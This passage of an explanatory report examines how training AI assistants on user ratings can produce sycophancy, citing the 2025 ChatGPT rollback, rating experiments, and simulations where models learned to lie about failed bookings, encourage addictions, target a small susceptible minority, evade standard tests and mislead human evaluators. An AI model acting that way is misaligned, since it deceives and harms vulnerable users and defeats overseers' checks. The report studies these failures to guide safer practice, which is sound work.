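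Adding a new reward can weaken an old one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.3 higher on predicted thumbs ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and thumbs ratings have 0.2, the flattering answer loses 0.16 and gains 0.06, so training favours frankness. With equal weights, it loses 0.10 and gains 0.15, so training favours flattery even though the main reward still scores it lower.

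OpenAI's pre-launch checks missed the model's sycophancy, which none of them tested for. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But the A/B tests partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the model had been trained to earn, so they were circular, like company tests of survey-based ranking. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

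OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but press reports suggest that the warning was clearer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation into the episode. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reportedly warned that a version called "HH" was too sycophantic, but HH won the A/B tests because people returned to it more often. If the newspaper is right, retention also favoured the sycophantic version, which weakens the case for using retention as an independent check on ratings.

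After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version may have had similar problems. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated copy of the New York Times investigation, describes emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March, before the update, from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

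### How people rate an assistant that takes their side

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how agreement alone affects ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken their side. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the person had done. The first experiment also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it.

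In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint). The table shows how much the approving replies changed people's answers, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

| | Story, tone varied | Story, source varied | Live chat |
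|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People gave approving replies higher ratings, and those replies made them less willing to apologise. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those who got approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others. People described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, which suggests that many didn't notice it was biased in their favour.

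The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference in ratings may come from people's dislike of being condemned. The live chatbot also condemned everyone in its group, including people who had behaved well, so some of its low ratings may have been fair. The story experiments avoid that problem because the forum had already judged those cases.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly with three versions of a chatbot and choose one to continue with. One version was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, offering several perspectives without taking sides. People chose the sycophantic version 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was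 easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice.

In another of their experiments, 391 people rated either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot on several kinds of support. The sycophantic one scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for validation and recognition of people's strengths. The two scored about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. People can apparently tell comfort from advice when they rate them separately, but a thumbs-up combines both in a single rating.

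Part of the effect on judgement that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disapproving chatbot pushing people to apologise. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. But the two teams measured different things, and Cheng and colleagues had found that people often take neutral replies as approval.

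### When extra flattery stops helping

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one, the frank version, to put accuracy first while staying respectful. Each version answered factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions (such as whether a four-day week should become standard) with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

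| Version | Correct after pushback | Respect, compared with frank version | Satisfaction, compared with frank version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 81.9% | | |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the frank version least and the other three about equally. Training a frank assistant on these ratings would probably make it more agreeable. Beyond the ordinary version's level of agreeableness, ratings stayed about the same, even though accuracy under pressure fell from 60 percent to 9. So if another change in training made a model more flattering, training on ratings like these wouldn't correct it.

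The experiment doesn't show that people prefer false answers. The policy questions had no correct answers, and the participants never saw the factual test. The instructions also affected tone, so people may have disliked the frank version's tone more than its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's feedback, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

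*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that too much flattery can slightly lower ratings. In the study, 1,500 people faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. In the ordinary version, 62 percent of the chatbot's arguments supported the person's leaning, compared with 77 percent in a more sycophantic version.

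The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82 percent of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart. It also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version had no detectable effect on how far apart people's decisions were. Users rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this last difference was only marginally significant.

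These ratings favoured the better answers, but only very slightly, and a developer with few or noisy ratings could easily miss the difference. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users like. They didn't test a version franker than the ordinary one, so their results are compatible with the low ratings Naveed and Fain found for frankness. The decisions were also less personal than a quarrel with a friend, where people may be keener to hear that they were right.

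### Approval of conversations that may mislead people

Those experiments used recruited participants, whereas *Who's in Charge?* examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave while using Anthropic's assistant Claude. The researchers used a model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the assistant, or act in ways that didn't reflect their own values. For example, some users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

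Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it's not just because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, was severe in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations.

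The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when people had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't really their own, probably because people often expressed regret in these conversations. Users may therefore give lower ratings once they have noticed a harm.

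The study can't show that people gave a thumbs-up *because* an answer was disempowering. It compares different conversations, so it doesn't show how the same person would have rated another answer to the same question. Someone who relies heavily on Claude may be grateful for almost any reply, as with the users who gave hearts to Meta's assistant. Users also rated whole conversations, and they chose whether to rate them.

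The researchers then tested whether a reward model would share this apparent preference. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best. Choosing from more answers didn't substantially change the share that were disempowering. A developer can evidently build a reward model with less of this bias than users' thumbs ratings seem to have, but this one didn't steer Claude away from such answers.

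### Why ratings and interests diverge

Users favour agreeable answers partly because they often can't check whether an answer is correct. People ask an assistant about medicine, law or history because they don't know the answer, so they have to judge the response partly by whether it sounds right, which favours responses that confirm what they already believe. The above-average ratings from people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs fit this explanation, since those people wouldn't have known the beliefs were false.

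Another is that users enjoy an agreeable answer immediately, while the harm comes later. Suppose 100 people each show an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. If it praises the plans, 80 of them give a thumbs-up, and if it points out the flaws, 50 do. A year later, most of those who heard praise may wish the assistant had warned them, but the developer's data will still show more thumbs-up for praise.

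Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence of such a delay in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Compared with participants who used a neutral chatbot, those who used a sycophantic one felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), which a rating at the end of each conversation would have missed. The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled this measure exploratory in advance. They found no difference in how much time people spent with others.

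The answer can also harm someone who never rates it. If an assistant persuades one partner that they owe no apology, much of the harm falls on the other partner, but the developer gets feedback only from the one who felt justified.

Ratings also favour agreeable answers because corrections and refusals deny people something they wanted. The low ratings for the frank assistant suggest that people penalise disagreement, or at least the way assistants usually express it. The evidence on refusals is weaker. Users rarely gave hearts to refusals by Meta's assistant, but a missing heart doesn't show that the user resented the refusal; a thumbs-down would be clearer evidence.

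### What users' feedback gets right

Users also helped to expose the April update. Many complained that it was obsequious, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it decided to withdraw the model.

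People liked the model in the A/B tests but complained about it days later. These results are compatible, because an average can rise while a minority strongly dislikes a change, and people who complain in public are as self-selected as those who press the thumbs buttons. Flattery may also please people at first and lose its effect with repetition, because someone who receives the same compliment on every question learns that it means nothing. OpenAI said it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which fits the idea that flattery loses its effect, but it published no figures that would confirm it.

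Even after the rollback, OpenAI described the thumbs reward as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If code doesn't run or an answer ignores half the question, the user can easily notice. Ratings are probably more reliable for such faults than for an assistant's opinion of a quarrel or a business idea, which the user may be unable or unwilling to judge fairly.

Sycophancy can also arise without user ratings. Developers usually train a model first on large amounts of text, then on example answers, and finally on preferences between answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage. Before preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92 percent of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by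 an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The largest later increase on one test, 11.7 points, came from a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out in-chat ratings as a cause. The models learned from public training sets, not from ratings by users of a live product. Many of the example answers also came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training themselves, which may have introduced some sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured activity inside the models that is associated with sycophancy and found more of it, on average, in the preferred answers in the training data than in the rejected ones. The preferences therefore did lean towards sycophancy, although they changed these models' behaviour less than many researchers had assumed.

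### How sycophantic are models in 2026?

According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), OpenAI has since added a training reward to reduce sycophancy, which it describes in its GPT-5 report. But sycophancy remains common across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no significant trend in either direction since 2024. They rated only each model's first reply, so they couldn't tell whether newer models hold their position better when users push back.

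Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested longer conversations. A simulated user sent each model five messages, pressing for a particular answer and adapting to the replies. Another model scored whether the assistant had given way without good reason or offered undeserved praise. It scored sympathy separately, so an assistant could acknowledge someone's distress without being scored as sycophantic. The eight widely used models tended to give way to the user under sustained pressure.

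Ordinary users would probably see this less often than the researchers did, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, if another model failed only one, kept that one. The results are more useful for comparing models and instructions than for estimating how often this happens. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy, but it also made them colder and more likely to ignore the feelings users had described. A developer who reduces sycophancy this way may therefore see ratings fall, both because some users dislike hearing that they are wrong and because others rightly complain that the assistant was cold.

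## Can a model learn to manipulate the people who rate it?

Models have learned to manipulate raters in simulations. Small models trained on simulated users' ratings lied about failed bookings and encouraged addictions. One did so only with the 2 percent of users who rewarded such behavior. There is less evidence from real people, and it is more disputed.

### Why ratings reward influence over the rater

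Training on ratings makes highly rated behaviour more likely. An answer can please a user by solving their problem, but also by flattering them, hiding a mistake or changing what they want. If those methods raise the rating, training reinforces them too, even though nobody intended it.

Users also reward different things, so a model can get higher ratings by treating them differently. For example, 20 of 1,000 users might give a thumbs-up only when the assistant validates them, and the other 980 only when it is candid.

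| What the model does | Thumbs-ups from the 20 | Thumbs-ups from the 980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is candid with everyone | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Validates everyone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Tells the groups apart perfectly | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Validates people who show a clue that 90% of the 20 and 1% of the 980 show | 18 | 970 | 988 |
| Validates people who show a clue that 90% of the 20 and 5% of the 980 show | 18 | 931 | 949 |

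Targeting scores highest if the model can recognise the 20 people who reward validation. Validating everyone who shows the clue raises the model's score only if more than half of them reward it. In the fourth row, 18 of about 28 do. In the fifth, only 18 of 67 do, so the model would score higher by being candid with everyone.

An incentive to manipulate raters doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do it. The model learns from ratings of answers it has written, so if it never encourages a gambler, it can't be rewarded for doing so.

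### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to manipulate the users who rate it. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through safety training. A second model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then trained Llama on them with KTO. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

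The study used four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as drinking or gambling and wanted to hear that giving in was fine, and the model learned to tell them so. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory.

In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that users couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user really wanted to go, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

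In the advice setting, simulated users were wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and the users became much more likely to go ahead. In the political setting, where it was already fairly sycophantic before training, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

The original model had behaved almost entirely well, apart from in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. It sometimes spread to other settings. For example, a model trained only on giving advice also lied about bookings. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

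### When only 2 percent of users are susceptible

In those runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. For a more realistic test, Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded validation of harmful behaviour, and the others rewarded appropriate advice. The model also saw background notes about the users, similar to the memory an assistant may keep. These notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

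Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the team's own summary, reports that gameable users fared about as badly at 2 percent as when they made up a larger share. The researchers argue that the number of examples matters more than the share, just as a model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5 percent of its training text. In a product with 100 million users, 2 percent would be two million people.

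The argument also depends on how easily the model can recognise gameable users. In the test where 2 percent of users were gameable, the notes came close to labelling them. The team also tried other clues, but in tests where half the users were gameable. Even when the clue was arbitrary, with gameable users liking red and the others liking blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful.

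When the two groups started with identical notes and messages, the model had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others. By the scoring in the table above, it would get 775 thumbs-ups from 1,000 users if half were gameable, compared with 500 for a model that was always candid. If only 20 users were gameable, it would get 799 at the same error rates, compared with 980 for the candid model. So the 2 percent result may not hold where the signs of susceptibility are faint, though long conversations and stored memories could make them clearer.

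Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. In one test, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asked whether to take a small amount to get through the week. The model urged him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, and advised against it when they described him as open to other ways of coping. In its reasoning, the model almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer looking there for bad intentions would mostly have found apparent concern. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent either way.

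### Safeguards that failed

The team first tried mixing publicly available safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the total.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions, including one that gave GPT-4o-mini written principles and one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming success and instead discouraged people from booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll describes a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival. The model warned that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring.

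Part of the problem was that the judge missed subtle steering in the booking and advice settings, even though in the booking setting it was shown the errors and told that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. The researchers think the model extrapolated from the borderline cases that remained. If slightly more encouraging answers keep getting better ratings, training can push a model towards answers far more encouraging than any it was trained on, even when the worst examples have been removed.

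Standard tests also failed to detect the change. Two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test showed little difference after training when every user was gameable, and no difference when 2 percent were. The model trained to give advice scored as less sycophantic than before. Adding safety data to the therapy training also improved the sycophancy scores but didn't remove the harmful behaviour. The tests contained few of the cues that triggered this behaviour, so a model that behaved badly only with certain users could pass them.

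### How realistic were the simulations?

The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, and they designed some of the settings so that harmful behaviour would get better ratings. For example, the booking tool failed every time, and users who took the harmful step in the advice setting had a good experience afterwards, which the team calls unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training can do when ratings favour harmful answers, but not how often real ratings favour them.

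Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough. The claim that some people reward validation is well supported. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated a chatbot higher when it took their side in a quarrel. It's less clear how many would reward encouragement to steal or to start using a drug again.

The simulated thumbs were also unusually informative, because they always marked the best- and worst-rated conversations. Real users rate few answers, and for many different reasons, which should make targeting harder to learn. But self-selection could make it easier if gameable users rate more often than others. If they rated 5 percent of answers and everyone else rated 0.5 percent, the 2 percent of users who were gameable would supply about 17 percent of the ratings.

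Commercial developers also combine ratings with other rewards, such as correctness and safety, whereas these models mostly learned from ratings alone. A strong second reward might outweigh the small gain from targeting. Williams and colleagues didn't test that, and they didn't train on real users, which they said would be costly and could raise ethical problems.

### Tests on other models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were gameable. The researchers used a different method, in which the model writes five answers to each prompt and learns from the differences in their ratings. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others.

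Larger models targeted gameable users less in the therapy setting, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and targeting, but more in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings.

To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from being more harmful than smaller ones. Larger models became clearly safer only when the notes also described the user's vulnerability and the two groups no longer differed in writing style. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at exploiting subtle signs, such as a message that seems to ask for approval. An ordinary chatbot is more likely to encounter these subtle signs than explicit warnings.

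Safety training offered some protection in the therapy setting. Two models with about seven billion parameters and no safety training behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models. But a model's initial behaviour poorly predicted what it would learn. Three of the Qwen models initially showed no difference between the two groups, and one of them ended up worse than the two smallest models in the family.

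This is a useful replication with a different training method, but it still relied on simulated users. The ratings also agreed poorly with those of a second model, and 14 billion parameters is small for 2026. The results don't show whether the largest assistants would be safer or more dangerous.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, looked for a broader effect on honesty. They trained a model on its conversations with simulated users, 10 percent of whom were biased, and its score on a deception test rose from 26.9 to 30.5 percent. This is weak evidence, because the score moved by similar amounts in their other experiments without a consistent pattern. For example, a model scored 30.6 percent when 30 percent of its training data was bad medical advice, but 26.7 percent when half of it was.

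### Misleading human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment with real people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program.

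This table shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became more convincing but hardly more accurate. Trained models supported wrong answers with plausible invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple checks evaluators tried.

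In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the set-up caused much of this. They accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll also co-led the simulated-user experiments. But they object that the model was given only a short opening extract of each story, which left about 87 percent of the questions unanswerable, and that the reward model was given none of the story. Since the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers, persuasive arguments were the main thing left to reward.

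Chandna and colleagues reran the Arena-vote version with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, the newer model did little better than chance. But its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, unlike in the original set-up, so the choice of model or another change must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming experiment, in which the software had cut off about a third of the prompts.

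Wen's team said the limited information was a deliberate part of the design, because human evaluators have limited information too. Many users do as well, but that doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model. The results with human evaluators still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't detect errors. The rerun suggests this is less likely when the model has the information it needs to answer correctly, because accurate answers can then earn the reward.

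Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. But an assistant with a memory may have a lot of information about the user who is about to rate it, which could let it target that user's particular weaknesses.

### Has this happened in a deployed assistant?

None of these studies documents a deployed assistant that learned from ratings to target susceptible users. The April 2025 ChatGPT update was a different failure, because it made the model more flattering in general.

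The closest evidence from a live product is in *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations. The researchers found that potentially disempowering conversations received higher ratings and were more common when users showed signs of vulnerability. Their share of rated conversations also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

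Targeting could produce both patterns, but so could simpler causes. People in a crisis may ask for more personal advice, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. The increase happened over several months, so the new models probably didn't cause all of it, and the researchers don't attribute it to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

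More speculatively, Williams and colleagues raise the possibility that training on user feedback contributed to cases in which companion chatbots encouraged vulnerable people to do serious harm. They note that the best-known cases occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on such feedback. One was Chai, whose developers had published a paper on training chatbots for engagement. But a few cases aren't enough to establish that the training was responsible, particularly since most companies disclose so little about how they train their chatbots. A stronger test would be to give the same messages, with and without signs that the user is susceptible, to versions of an assistant from before and after training on ratings.

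## How should an assistant's developer collect and use ratings?

Ratings are most useful for finding faults and most dangerous as a training reward, because training keeps selecting whatever behavior raises them. Using them to compare new versions of an assistant, or to block bad ones, is less useful than finding faults but safer than training on them.

Ignoring ratings would avoid the danger, but it has drawbacks too. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and immediately cut off access to the old model. Platformer considered GPT-5 clearly better at coding and creative writing, yet the switch caused a large backlash. One user, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. The backlash shows how much tone mattered to some users, which a test of coding ability can't measure. It doesn't show that GPT-4o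 was better for them, since the most committed protesters were a small group and some may have missed the flattery.

Annotators and simulated users can't fully replace real users. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor can closely reproduce the computer its coding model works on, but that the person directing the model is much harder to simulate.

### Finding faults

A developer puts the least optimization pressure on ratings by using them only to choose which conversations to examine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test set, "User Flagged Failures", of conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. A separate model with web access checks the new model's answers for errors. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new model made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims on such conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant.

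Users' reports determine the test cases but not the score, so pleasing users doesn't raise a model's score. It also matters less that the people who report errors are unusual, since a real error needs fixing whoever finds it. However, users can report only the errors they notice. The 37.3 percent may also overstate the general improvement, because if the set includes GPT-5.3's own failures, any other model would tend to do better on it, even one that makes just as many errors overall.

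### Comparing and blocking releases

Ratings have more influence when a developer uses them to choose between versions, and how much more depends on the selection rule. If the ratings of candidate versions follow a bell curve, always releasing the best-rated of ten would put the released version's rating about 1.5 standard deviations above the average candidate's. Rejecting only the worst-rated tenth would raise the average rating by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly an eighth as much. Using ratings only as a veto therefore makes it much less likely that a version is chosen because it flatters users.

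Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts as this kind of veto, alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality, safety and how well the assistant follows instructions. They warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict.

Using ratings only to veto new versions can still cause harm if the veto is automatic. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people rated a frank assistant lower than a more agreeable one, so a developer who rejected every lower-rated version might never release a less sycophantic model. When ratings fall, the developer has good reason to find out what users disliked. Higher ratings are weak grounds for overruling testers who have noticed a problem, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

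According to Cunningham and colleagues, online platforms often judge a team's work over 6 to 12 months by comparison with a holdback group. An assistant's developer could also run this longer test by keeping a random group of users on a version trained without ratings. Maintaining a second model would be expensive, but the comparison would show what the ratings contributed.

### Ratings as a training reward

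Training uses ratings constantly, rather than once as a launch decision does. Meta's experiment with hearts trained on more than a million examples (about 10,000 steps of 128 examples), each the highest-scoring of four answers. Even a small bias in the reward can have a large effect after that much selection. Han and colleagues also found it hard to tell what the assistant had learned, partly because users, not researchers, had defined what the reward measured.

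GPT-4o's training seems to have had a similar result. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Staff called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept using these signals in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This account comes from people involved in the training and reporters' sources, not published experiments, but it fits the evidence that ratings improve how answers feel more than whether they are correct.

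Coding is better suited to training on users' responses because users can notice faults more easily. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with when real users are trying to get something done. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. Their argument depends mostly on that condition, which is much less safe to assume for personal advice.

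### Asking at random and keeping a record

Permanent buttons work well for reporting faults because people can press them as soon as something goes wrong. A developer should measure satisfaction by asking users about randomly chosen answers, as platforms do with surveys.

Asking about randomly chosen answers produces few ratings. Suppose an assistant gives 10 million answers a day and asks about one in every 1,000. If 2 percent of people respond, the developer gets 1,400 ratings a week, enough to estimate the share of satisfied respondents to within about 3 percentage points. But Meta trained its reward model on 100,000 hearts, and this developer would need 71 weeks to collect that many ratings. The developer could instead train a model on more plentiful data, then use the random ratings to check it and to find the kinds of conversation where that model goes wrong.

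The developer should also record every question it shows, which answer and model version the question was about, and whether the user responded to it or dismissed it. Without this record, a missing rating could mean that the user was indifferent, didn't see the question or had already left. With it, the developer can calculate response rates and apply inverse propensity weighting, although the weighting can't correct for differences the developer doesn't observe.

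Answers to a question about a specific quality are easier to interpret than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Cunningham and colleagues point out that someone who clicks "like" on a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys might like the awards, the artist or the dress. Similarly, a thumbs-up on an assistant's answer might be for its warmth or its accuracy. Asking "Did this solve your problem?" in some conversations and "Did you find any mistakes?" in others would help separate the two, while still asking each person only one question. However, a user who reports no mistakes may have missed some.

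### Asking again once the result is known

Users can often judge advice better after they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether ratings given with this hindsight make better training data. In their main setting, a chatbot helped customers choose between three products. It could see all the products' features, but customers had to ask about them. The researchers scored each decision like this:

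| Customer's decision | Score |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product without the feature they need | −1 |
| Buys a suitable product | Lowest price of a suitable product ÷ price paid |

Researchers trained one chatbot on preferences given right after the conversation, and another on preferences given after the customer learned whether the purchase met their needs. A larger language model played the customers and supplied the preferences. In one set of runs, training on immediate preferences raised satisfaction while the average score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

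The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate preferences | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
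| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. An immediate rating depends on the outcome the customer expects, so a chatbot can raise it by falsely promising a good one. The promise no longer raises the rating once the customer knows the outcome.

Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes in training so that nobody had to suffer the consequences of bad advice. They argue that this works even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. The chatbot then can't increase its reward by distorting the predicted outcome.

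The experiment shows the value of better information more than the value of waiting. Participants learned the result in the same session and could check whether the product met a clear requirement. Advice about whether to leave a job has no such test, and the outcome may depend on many things besides the advice. Many people would also not answer a survey sent days later, including those who had stopped using the assistant.

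A practical compromise is to ask users for a rating when they would naturally know the result. For example, a developer could wait until the user next opens the app to ask whether a recipe worked. Jackson and colleagues expect coding assistants to get less frequent but clearer feedback as they take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

Some effects can't be traced to any single answer. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used a neutral chatbot. To detect such a change, a developer would have to compare randomly assigned groups and ask people about their lives as well as about the assistant.

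### Learning from users' replies

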